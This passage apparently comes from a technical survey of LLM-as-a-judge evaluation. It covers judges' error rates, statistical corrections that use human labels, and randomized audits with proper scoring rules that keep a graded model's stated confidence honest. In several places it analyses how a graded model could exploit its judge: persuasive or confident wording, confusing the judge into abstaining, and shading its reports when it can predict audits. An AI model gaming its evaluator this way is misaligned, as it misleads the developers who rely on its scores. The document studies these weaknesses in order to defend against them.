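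Correcting with the judge's average error rates makes this worse. The SQL system was right 52.6 per cent of the time, and the judge passed 66.4 per cent of its answers. Using the pooled rates of 11.1 and 30.7 per cent, the standard correction gives

(0.664 − 0.111) / 0.582 ≈ 0.95

The corrected estimate is 95 per cent, much further from the truth than the uncorrected one. For the other five systems, the same correction turns a true accuracy of 14 per cent into about 6 per cent. The evaluator would still correctly rank the SQL system first. The two Qwen judges both ranked the system with no retrieval first, though it was right only 4.2 per cent of the time, because they passed 68 and 91 per cent of its wrong answers. Vossler and colleagues' ranking theorem assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model it grades, but here the rates differed between systems.

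With access to the SQL queries and their results, Claude Opus 5.5 gave that system an accuracy of 52.2 per cent, almost exactly the true figure. But it passed 26 per cent of the wrong answers and failed 24 per cent of the correct ones. These errors roughly cancelled out, so checking only the overall accuracy would not have revealed them.

These comparisons do not show that the wording of the SQL answers misled the judge. Some of the SQL system's queries computed a mean instead of a median or counted the wrong materials, and these mistakes may have been harder to spot. Most grading batches also contained answers from only one system, so the other answers in a batch may have influenced how the judge graded each one. Whatever the cause, a model that learned the pattern could exploit it.

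### What repetition can average out

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. The flip rate, the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6 per cent. Verdicts on most questions were far more stable, with a median flip rate of 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other. But eight questions for each judge exceeded 20 per cent, and one reached 56 per cent, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

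The average probably overstates the inconsistency of ordinary grading, since Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some flips may come from order rather than chance. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. Both judges are small models from an older generation.

Claude Opus 5.5 was much steadier in Han and colleagues' study. When it regraded 300 answers, it repeated 99.7 per cent of its verdicts with the reference and 97.3 per cent without. Yet about 15 per cent of its verdicts without the reference were wrong, so random flips can explain at most about three of those 15 percentage points, and the remaining errors would recur on every attempt. *JudgeSense* (2026) cautions that high repeat rates can miss some drift, because a yes-or-no format hides any change that does not cross the line between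 yes and no, whereas a five-point scale would show it.

Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict makes an error less likely only if the judge usually gets that item right. If a judge passes a particular correct answer 90 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 verdicts will fail it about three times in 10,000. If the judge passes it only 40 per cent of the time, a single verdict fails it 60 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 fails it 75 per cent of the time. Yagubyan found that 11 trials were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict with 95 per cent probability, but the 50-trial verdict may itself be wrong.

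How the evaluator combines the verdicts also matters for honesty. Averaging the scores from 11 verdicts reduces their variance but does not change q, the chance of a pass, so the best report stays the same. Scoring against the majority verdict changes q, which moves the best report closer to p if the judge's errors are mostly random and can move it further away if they are not.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested stability more strictly in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They planned to use judging models to track whether a partly written solution was heading towards the right answer, and they set pass marks for the models in advance. The project ended when the models failed to meet them. The audit covers 52,988 request attempts, but the main results rest on much smaller samples.

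In one experiment, a model estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic task was correct. Repeating the question changed the typical estimate by only 0.007, but the order of the four solutions was unstable: across 31 groups, the median rank correlation between repeats was 0.40, against a required 0.90. In about 84 per cent of the tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. The median gap between the two closest estimates was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so any random variation could swap them. Simulations with up to 748,000 calls never reached the required correlation, because averaging repeated estimates can't separate tied solutions.

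In the other campaign, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 pairs of identical requests, the two in each pair a day apart, asking for a ranking of ten candidates. The full ranking was the same in 78 pairs, short of the required 99. The top choice was the same in 95, and 98.6 per cent of the pairwise orderings agreed. Whether this judge is stable enough therefore depends on which of these the evaluator needs. Repeats agreed about as often within a day (80.5 per cent) as across days (80.0 per cent), so the delay did not cause the disagreement. A likely cause is that shared servers process requests in batches, whose size slightly alters the arithmetic.

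The same audit found an error that repeating the question would not remove. The model answered A or B, and when the researchers reversed which letter meant "correct", the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse too, with a median correlation of −0.63. The preference for one meaning also differed between correct and incorrect solutions, so an evaluator could not subtract it as a constant. Because the evaluator knows what to vary in this case, asking each question with both letter assignments and averaging the answers cancels most of the bias.

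### Errors that judges share

Adding different judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks. The majority verdict was wrong on 19 per cent of items in HaluEval, which tests for hallucinations; 21 per cent in LLMEval²; 23 per cent in MMLU, a set of knowledge questions; 34 per cent in Chatbot Arena; and 37 per cent in LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs. The Chatbot Arena figure is measured against human preferences, which differ from person to person.

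The majority vote of the 17 judges was wrong on 23 per cent of MMLU items. If the judges erred independently and each was right 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be wrong on only 4 per cent. Independent judges would produce the 23 per cent error rate if each was right only about 59 per cent of the time. Shared errors are a more plausible explanation than such low accuracy, and Ba and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena in which every judge chose the wrong answer.

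They also tried to identify the unreliable verdicts without trusted labels. Their risk score is higher when the panel's preference is weak, when a judge's verdict differs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, or when changing the order of the answers or the grading instructions changes the result. In the half of the items with the lowest scores, the error rate fell to 6 per cent on MMLU and 24 per cent on LLMBar. The score can help an evaluator decide which items to send to a person, but it cannot supply the missing limit on the noise, because calculating those error rates required the true labels.

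*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on 92 HealthBench items where a specialised decision model gave the wrong verdict, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 27.5 per cent expected if errors were independent. Combining the three models' verdicts never beat the best single judge on any dataset, although the researchers chose that judge using the same data, which favours it in the comparison. Mixing model families may help somewhat, because two judges from one family provide less evidence than two independent judges would. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that five open models disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them.

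### Rubrics and prompts

Evaluators often try to limit a judge's discretion with a rubric, a list of criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how closely judges' overall verdicts followed their scores on five criteria, such as correctness and style. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult user queries, and fitted a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores. The regression left 26 per cent of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52 to 61 per cent for QwQ-32B and 71 to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The lower figures for the last two models are with reasoning switched on.

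Unexplained variance doesn't measure how often a judge is wrong, because a judge could follow its rubric exactly and still misjudge whether an answer is correct, or reach the right verdict for a reason the rubric omits. The instructions also asked the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for each question, and a single regression treats any such adjustment as unexplained. The result does show that an evaluator can learn little from a written rubric about how some judges reach a verdict, so the rubric can't replace measured error rates.

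Measured error rates also change with the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or not. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy rarely changed much. When leniency changes and accuracy does not, one of e0 and e1 rises and the other falls. A model being scored would then have a different best report under each prompt, even though the prompts would seem interchangeable if compared only on accuracy.

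### Authorship, length and style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges recognise and favour their own output, and later work linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. If familiarity explains the preference, a judge could also favour a model from another company that writes much as the judge does.

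Recent figures for the size of self-preference are hard to find. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) counts how often a judge passes an answer that two other judges fail, and compares the rate for models from the judge's own provider with the rate for other models. This needs no trusted labels, but it misses any leniency that all three judges share. In Han and colleagues' study, Qwen3-14B graded its own answers and, without a reference answer, passed four times as many wrong ones as Claude Opus 5.5 did. That could be self-preference or lack of ability, and the data can't separate the two because Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers. Reference answers seem to help here as well. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had them.

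Length and order effects vary with the language. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as a judge by padding answers with redundant text and swapping the order of the two answers in each pair. Padding caused the judge to err more often in Hindi than in English. After a swap, it kept its verdict on only 48 per cent of the Swahili pairs. The two weaknesses have different consequences for elicitation because the evaluator can randomise the order, while the model being scored controls the length of its answers.

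A model that optimises for the judge's approval might also find features that sway the judge much more than length does. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which deliberate manipulation inflated the scores that several leading judges gave. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its error rate on answers designed to exploit it. A later section considers judges that face larger, deceptive models.

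### Stated confidence

A model that reports a probability can influence a judge most directly through that probability. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) lists confident phrasing among the features that judges are known to reward, along with length and language that imitates the rubric. But none of the studies in this section measures e0 and e1 at different levels of stated confidence. Without those rates, an evaluator who shows the judge the report can't calculate q(r), the chance of a pass at each report, so they can't tell how much exaggeration the score rewards.

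In a simple experiment, researchers could take answers with known labels, attach different confidence statements to the same text, and record the pass rates separately for correct and wrong answers. For a judge that defers to the model with λ = 0.2, raising the stated confidence from 50 to 90 per cent would raise both pass rates by 8 percentage points. With about 700 correct and 700 wrong answers at each confidence level, that difference would be three times its standard error. Fewer answers would be enough if every level used the same ones.

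## Correcting judge-based results with a sample of human labels

Suppose an evaluator has a judge's labels for 10,000 answers and can pay people to label 200 answers from the same model. The judge's labels give a precise but biased estimate of the model's accuracy, while an estimate from the human labels is unbiased but imprecise. Combining the two sets of labels can remove the bias, and sometimes gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Most methods for combining them treat the human label as the true label Y.

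### Estimating the judge's error rates

If a model's true accuracy is a, the judge passes a share e0 + J·a of its answers. Solving for a gives

a = (pass rate − e0) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It applies the surrogate correction to an average instead of a single score.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the example of a judge with e0 = 0.3 and e1 = 0.1, so that J = 0.6, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. At a true accuracy of 75 per cent, the judge wrongly passes 7.5 per cent of all answers and wrongly fails the same share, so the raw score is correct. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent scores 60 per cent, and one with 90 per cent scores 84. The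 errors also shrink differences between models, so a real improvement from 50 to 60 per cent appears as a rise from 60 to 66. The estimator recovers the true 50 per cent from the raw score of 60 as (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50.

The evaluator has to estimate e0 from the wrong answers in the human sample and e1 from the correct ones. If there are m0 wrong and m1 correct answers, and the judge's labels are so plentiful that they add no uncertainty of their own, the variance of the estimate is about

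[(1 − a)²·e0(1 − e0)/m0 + a²·e1(1 − e1)/m1] / J²

With a = 0.5 and 100 answers of each kind, the 95 per cent margin of error is 8.9 percentage points. Averaging the 200 human labels alone gives a margin of 6.9 points, so the evaluator would do better to discard this judge's 10,000 labels than to use them in this way.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, its error rate must be below about 15 per cent when the evaluated model is right half the time, and below about 7 per cent when it is right 90 per cent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

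### Adding the average difference between humans and judge

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, does not need the error rates. It starts from an identity: a model's accuracy equals the average of Z plus the average of Y − Z. The evaluator computes the first average from the judge's labels and the second from the human sample:

accuracy ≈ judge's pass rate + average of (Y − Z) in the human sample

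If the judge passes 60 per cent of the answers, and passes 10 percentage points more of the human sample than people do, the estimate is 50 per cent. The identity holds however bad the judge is, even if its errors are reversed on some questions, vary from one item to the next or depend on the wording of the answer. The estimate is therefore unbiased without any limit on the noise, as long as the evaluator draws the human sample at random from the answers in question.

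The judge's quality affects only the precision of the corrected estimate. When judge labels are plentiful, the estimate's variance is that of Y − Z divided by the number of human labels. In the example from Lee and colleagues, with a = 0.5, people and the judge disagree on 20 per cent of answers, which gives a variance of 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 per label, compared with 0.25 for human labels alone. With 200 human labels, the margin of error is 6.0 points.

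A tuned version lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the judge:

accuracy ≈ human average + λ·(judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the human sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. When judge labels are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of Y and Z divided by the variance of Z. In the example it is 0.625, which reduces the margin of error to 5.5 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 320 human labels. The best λ is zero for a useless judge and negative for a reversed one.

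Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking holds generally for pass-or-fail labels. Prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples if the human sample is random and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. In simulations with 2,000 answers and a judge that wrongly failed 40 per cent of good answers and wrongly passed 40 per cent of bad ones, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned version.

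Another test of the methods used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the human sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the average width of the 90 per cent intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for the tuned version, 0.35 to 0.44 for the ordinary version and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is almost the whole range from 0 to 1. In some cases, intervals around the raw judge score never contained the true win rate. But 40 to 50 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so even the best method gained little or nothing from these judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

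### When the human sample does not match the answers

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. Evaluators often collect human labels once and reuse them for later models with a different accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased in that case if the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. In their simulation, the tested model was right 50 per cent of the time, while accuracy in the human-labelled sample ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

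The table applies the formulas to two mismatches. In the first, the judge has e0 = 0.3 and e1 = 0.1, and the human sample comes from a model that is right 75 per cent of the time. In the second, the evaluator draws the human sample before the training in the earlier persuasion example. That training lowers the model's accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent but raises the judge's pass rate to 85 per cent. The margins of error are for the case without a mismatch.

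| Method | Margin with 200 human labels | Human sample too easy (truth: 50%) | Sample drawn before training (truth: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points | 75% | 80% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.9 points | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction-powered | 6.0 points | 60% | 91% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 5.5 points | 66% | 87% |

None of the methods works under the second mismatch, because the judge's errors have changed as well as the model's accuracy. A new random sample of human labels, drawn after training, would show that the judge now passes 25 percentage points more answers than people do, and prediction-powered inference would then give the correct 60 per cent. This works even though the model caused the judge's errors, provided the answers are final before the evaluator draws the sample. During training, the evaluator would need new human labels each time the answers change noticeably.

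A sample of human labels pooled over several models can also mislead. For the SQL system in Han and colleagues' study, whose true accuracy was 52.6 per cent, correcting by the average difference between human and judge labels across all six systems lowers the judge's estimate only from 66.4 to about 64 per cent. This is closer than the 95 per cent obtained from pooled error rates, but the evaluator needs human labels for this system's own answers to remove the bias.

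### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

Developers sometimes need a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model fails less than 25 per cent of the time. *Noisy but Valid* converts such a threshold into one for the judge's labels. If the true failure rate is f, the judge fails a share e1 + J·f of the answers, so the evaluator can compare the share the judge fails with e1 + 0.25·J. To allow for uncertainty about e0 and e1, the evaluator lowers the threshold by a margin that shrinks as the human sample grows.

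With e0 = 0.3 and e1 = 0.1, the converted threshold is also 25 per cent. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of approving a model that fails too often. The judge's failure rate must then be below 19.3 per cent, which corresponds to an estimated true failure rate of 15.4 per cent. A test using only the 100 human labels would approve models with up to about 17.9 per cent failures in the sample, so it is less likely to reject a good model. If the evaluator knew e0 and e1 exactly, the limit on the judge's failure rate would be 23.8 per cent. The paper calls the loss of power from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap".

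The experiments covered small classifiers on toxic comments and hate speech, and a 7-billion-parameter model on safety prompts. The risk of wrong approval stayed near 5 per cent. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually approved more of the good models, especially when the judge was poor, though they too approved fewer than the test with known error rates. Explicit error rates have the advantage of showing the developer what is wrong with a judge. The 5 per cent guarantee is approximate, because the theorem adds error terms that shrink only with the square root of the sample sizes. The rate e0 is hard to estimate for a model that rarely fails, because if it fails 5 per cent of the time, 100 human labels contain only about five failures.

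The test also depends on when the evaluator draws the human sample. In the persuasion example, the rates measured before training convert a 25 per cent threshold for true failures into a 30 per cent threshold for the judge's labels. After training, the judge fails only 15 per cent of the answers, so the model passes even with the safety margin, although its true failure rate is 40 per cent.

### Estimated limits on the judge's error

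*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates accuracy and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most likely. It restricts each error rate to an interval calculated from the same human labels. If the judge passes 8 of 25 wrong answers, for example, e0 must lie between about 0.23 and 0.44. The paper deliberately keeps these intervals narrow by using a 75 per cent confidence level, so each one will miss the true rate about one time in four.

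On toxic comments and on safety prompts, the mean squared error of this estimate was up to 9 per cent lower than with the tuned prediction-powered method. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. Compared with the strongest competing method, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23 per cent on the comments and 30 per cent on the safety prompts. Achieving a 30 per cent reduction by adding human labels would take roughly 40 per cent more of them.

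The theory covers a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes the error rates at assumed values. If these values are wrong, collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias, so with enough data the unconstrained estimate becomes more accurate. When failures are rare, a wrong value for e1 biases the estimate most. The intervals apply only to average error rates, so they do not make the noise bounded.

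### Why weak judges can help

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against keeping only the most accurate judges when the goal is a probability that one answer is better than another and human labels are available to calibrate it. A judge that is right 30 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its votes. If judges err independently, the best weight for a judge with accuracy h is ln[h/(1 − h)], which is −0.85 at 30 per cent accuracy and +0.85 at 70 per cent. Only a judge at exactly 50 per cent gets no weight. Even a judge of middling accuracy can help by disagreeing with the others on difficult items, since the evaluator can then lower its confidence on those items. In theory, adding a judge can never raise the lowest achievable Brier or log penalty, because the evaluator can ignore its votes.

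Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with panels of the three, five or ten most accurate judges on four benchmarks. Before calibration, the small panels often did better. After calibration, the full panel had the lower log penalty in 11 of 12 comparisons. On RewardBench 2, for example, the penalty was 0.006 for all 174 judges and 0.013 for the top five. The exception was the comparison with the top ten on LLMBar, where the full panel included two judges that were right less than half the time. In practice, Li recommends removing judges that are reliably below chance, although in theory their votes can be useful.

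The penalties are surprisingly low. On JudgeBench, the calibrated full panel had a log penalty of 0.016, which means it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98 per cent. Before calibration, the same panel chose the correct answer only 74 per cent of the time. Calibration adjusts a few parameters and adds no new information about individual items, so such a large improvement needs an explanation, and the theoretical argument is more convincing than these figures.

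The argument is also of limited use against unbounded noise. The evaluator can use a reversed judge only after learning from human labels that it is reversed. If the judge is reversed on some questions and reliable on others, no single weight is right for both.

### Judges that abstain

An evaluator can also discard the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, ask a judge to compare two answers in both orders and average the probabilities it gives to the same answer. The closer this average is to one half, the more uncertain the judge is. The evaluator accepts a verdict if the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise treats the judge as abstaining.

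The evaluator uses human labels to set the threshold. For a target error rate of 10 per cent, each accepted error in the labelled sample counts as +0.9 and each accepted correct verdict as −0.1. The evaluator chooses the highest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. If the judge accepts 500 labelled pairs, for example, at most 49 verdicts may be wrong. The limit is −1 instead of 0 to allow for the most the next, unlabelled pair could add. This guarantees that the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most 10 per cent on average, assuming exchangeability, which means roughly that the labelled pairs are like a random sample of all the pairs the judge will see.

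On MT-Bench conversations, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26.9 per cent of pairs when it had to answer every time. With a target error rate of 10 per cent, it accepted 24.6 per cent of the pairs and was wrong on 9.7 per cent of those, while Llama-3.1-70B accepted 54.3 per cent. With a 5 per cent target, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 1.8 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B 7.2 per cent.

The guarantee does not require a capable judge, but it holds only on average over the accepted verdicts. A judge that shares the popular belief about Venus will be confidently wrong about "Mercury" in either order, so the evaluator will accept its verdict. Badshah and colleagues mention strategic behaviour by the graded model as a limitation. A model that learns to make the judge confident can raise the error rate among accepted verdicts after the evaluator has set the threshold. Abstention can also reward a model for confusing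 the judge. If a developer used the Brier score and gave 0 to answers on which the judge abstains, those answers would earn the highest possible score.

### From a correct average to a single answer

The estimators can also correct an average Brier score. The evaluator averages S(r, Z) and adds the average of S(r, Y) − S(r, Z) from the human sample, which removes the bias of the published figure. But if a developer trains a model on the judge's labels, adding this correction to every score doesn't change the model's incentive, because the correction is the same constant for every report. The best report is still q, the chance of a pass from the judge. To change the incentive, the developer needs to build checks into the reward for each answer.

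A different approach improves the label itself by using the judge's confidence. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a judge with no reference answer estimates the probability c that an answer is correct, which is used as the reward. The researchers average c over the two orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then calibrate it by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Both the judge and the calibration stay fixed during training.

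Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, close to the 76.9 per cent it reached when trained with the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so most of the gain came from the judge's information. On the answers the model produced during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a judge that used the same underlying model but read its probabilities in the usual way. They found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge.

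This is encouraging evidence about endogenous noise, since the judge stayed calibrated when the answers changed. But the judge, which the researchers' company built, is about 15 times the size of the trained model, and 100 steps may be too few for training to expose the judge's weaknesses. Calibration was also worse on difficult problems. When the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while 17 per cent were correct.

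The experiment rewarded correct answers and did not ask the model for its confidence. A developer could elicit confidence by replacing the label with c, which gives the score

c·S(r, 1) + (1 − c)·S(r, 0)

The model's best report is then the average value of c that it expects. This report is honest only if the average of c equals p given everything the model knows about the question. Calibration does not guarantee this, because a judge that gives 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70 per cent of the answers are correct, but it rewards the model for always reporting 0.7. The condition is also much harder to verify with a human sample than calibration is. On the difficult problems above, the model would overstate its confidence by about 11 percentage points on average.

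### When raters reasonably disagree

All these corrections become harder to interpret when an answer has no single true label. Whether a reply is rude, for example, may depend on how the rater understands the word. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a rater could consider several ratings correct. Evaluators usually tell raters to choose only one, and people and language models may resolve the ambiguity differently.

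Suppose raters consider both "rude" and "not rude" reasonable for 40 of 100 replies, but choose "rude" when they have to pick one. Judge A also picks "rude" for those 40 and makes 10 mistakes on the 60 clear cases, so it agrees with the raters 90 per cent of the time. Judge B picks "not rude" for the 40 and makes no mistakes on the clear cases, so it agrees with them only 60 per cent of the time. A scores higher on the usual comparison, although B never gives a verdict that the raters consider wrong.

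Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for a "response set", meaning every rating they consider reasonable. They compared the approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets.

In such cases, e0 and e1 combine the judge's mistakes with differences in how people and the judge resolve ambiguity. Prediction-powered inference still gives an unbiased estimate of how often people would pass the answers under the same instructions, but that rate is no longer the model's accuracy. Elicitation also needs a new target, such as the chance that a randomly chosen rater would pass the answer. A developer could ask the model for this probability and score its report against such a rater's verdict with a strictly proper score, which rewards an honest forecast of human opinion.

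## Random checks and limits on an answer's influence over its own score

To change a model's incentive and not just an average result, an evaluator has to include the trusted label in the scores of individual answers. Checking a few answers at random is enough if the evaluator weights each check correctly.

### A score with random audits

Suppose the evaluator audits each answer with probability π, using a lottery that does not depend on the report, the answer or the judge's label. Let A be 1 if the lottery selects the answer and 0 otherwise. The audited score is

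S(r, Z) + (A/π)·[S(r, Y) − S(r, Z)]

An unaudited answer gets the usual score against the judge's label. An audited answer also gets the difference between the two scores, multiplied by 1/π to make up for the answers that nobody checked. Because A/π averages 1, the expected score for any given r, Y and Z is

S(r, Z) + [S(r, Y) − S(r, Z)] = S(r, Y)

The judge's label cancels out. This step assumes nothing about Z, so it holds even if the judge is reversed on some questions or its errors depend on the report or the wording. A model that believes p again expects p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0), and if S is strictly proper, reporting r = p is the only way to maximize that expected score.

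The table shows the Brier version for "Mercury" with a report of 0.7 and an audit rate of 5 per cent.

| Answer | Judge's label | Score without audit | Score with audit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Correct | Fail | −0.49 | 7.51 | −0.09 |
| Wrong | Pass | −0.09 | −8.09 | −0.49 |
| Wrong | Fail | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

Damani and colleagues' calibration reward can take the same form. In the earlier persuasion example, audits at any positive rate make the plain answer earn a higher reward than the persuasive one, as it would with true labels.

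The weighting has a published precedent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* divides the score of a conditional forecast by the probability of the condition that occurred. This weighted score is strictly proper if every condition has a positive probability. In the earlier example, a doctor who sometimes chose the treatment with the worse forecast could use it to remove the forecaster's incentive to lie. The audited score has the same form without the judge's terms. Adding those terms applies to a single score the method that prediction-powered inference applies to an average. Statisticians call the combination of the weighting and these terms augmented inverse probability weighting.

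### What the audits cost

The audits increase the variance of the score by

[(1 − π)/π] × the mean of [S(r, Y) − S(r, Z)]²

The factor in front is 19 at an audit rate of 5 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, the squared difference is (2r − 1)² when the judge is wrong and zero when it is right. If a model honestly reports 0.7 and the judge has e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, the judge is wrong 13 per cent of the time, so the mean squared difference is 0.16 × 0.13, or about 0.021. With 5 per cent audits, the total variance is then about 13 times that of scoring every answer against the truth.

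The judge affects only this variance. The evaluator could replace S(r, Z) in both places with any other function of the report and the judge's label, and the expected score would still be S(r, Y). One choice that needs no judge is −r(1 − r), an honest model's expected Brier score. Using the judge gives lower variance than this only if the judge's error rate is below p(1 − p). That limit is 21 per cent at p = 0.7 but less than 5 per cent at p = 0.95, where this judge is wrong about 10 per cent of the time and so adds variance.

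For the persuasion example, telling the two styles apart by three standard errors takes about 1,600 answers per style, including about 80 that are audited. If every answer had a trusted label, about 87 answers per style would be enough, so the judge saves very few trusted labels here. Training also needs audits throughout, so a run that scores a million answers at a 5 per cent audit rate needs 50,000 trusted labels.

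The evaluator can use audits more efficiently by varying the audit rate with the report, as long as it divides each audit's contribution to the score by the rate it used for that report. Under the Brier score, the label makes little difference to the score of a report r near one half, so the evaluator can audit those reports less often. If reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, auditing in proportion to |2r − 1| reduces the added variance by about a quarter for the same number of audits.

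The model must not be able to predict which answers the lottery will select for audit. With the judge above, a model with a credence of 0.7 that can predict there will be no audit scores best by reporting 0.69, the judge's chance of a pass. If it can predict an audit, it scores best by reporting 20 × 0.7 − 19 × 0.69, or 0.89. The two reports average 0.70 over many answers, but neither matches the model's credence.

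The audited score also needs a trusted label that the answer cannot influence. If the auditor makes mistakes, the best report is the probability that the auditor passes the answer. If the auditor is known to err at most 2 per cent of the time in each direction, the best report stays within 0.02 of p, however bad the judge is. But if persuasive writing also misleads the auditor, the label noise is endogenous again.

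### Checks backed by penalties

Tax offices and examiners usually back their checks with penalties instead of weights. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider students who take an exam at home and report their own marks. Each student has a true competence t between 0 and 1 and wants the highest possible grade. The examiner can retest a few students under supervision. Honesty must always be a best strategy, no honest student may get less than t, and no grade may fall below −ξ.

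Their mechanism has a cutoff c. A student who reports c or less gets the grade c without a retest. For a higher report r, the examiner retests with probability

(r − c)/(r + ξ)

and gives the grade r unless the retest contradicts it, in which case the grade is −ξ. A liar who reports r therefore expects r − (r − c), or exactly c, and an honest student always gets at least c. With c = 0.5 and no negative grades, a report of 0.9 leads to a retest 44 per cent of the time. Allowing a grade of −1 reduces this to 21 per cent. Meir and colleagues prove that for any other mechanism satisfying these rules, some cutoff does at least as well on both the number of retests and the amount by which grades exceed competence. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, retesting 20 per cent of students keeps the average excess below 5 per cent of the scale.

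The proof assumes that a retest reveals t exactly. When a retest is noisy, an honest student can do worse on it and receive the penalty. The problem is worse for stated confidence, even if the audit is perfect. An audit of "Mercury" gives 1 or 0, never 0.7, so this mechanism would treat every honest report of 0.7 that it checked as a lie. A rule that punished only results below the report would still punish three in ten of those honest reports.

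A proper scoring rule solves this problem because it doesn't have to decide whether a particular report was a lie. Meir and colleagues use 2rs − r², where s is the result of the retest. With Y in place of s, this is the calibration reward. Their simplest mechanism retests with probability r and gives

- 1/4 + r to a student without a retest
- 2s − 3/4 to a student with one.

The expected grade is 1/4 + 2rt − r², which is highest at r = t. An honest student expects 1/4 + t², which is never less than t. At r = 0.7, the grade is 0.95 without a retest. With a retest, it is 1.25 if the result is 1 and −0.75 if the result is 0.

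A student's expected grade, averaged over being retested and not being retested, has to follow the scoring rule. Meir and colleagues show that if the examiner applies 2rs − r² only to retested students and gives the others their reported mark plus a constant, students report honestly only if everyone is retested. Otherwise, they exaggerate in the hope of avoiding a retest. An evaluator of language models can avoid this conflict because an unaudited score doesn't have to be at least as high as the report.

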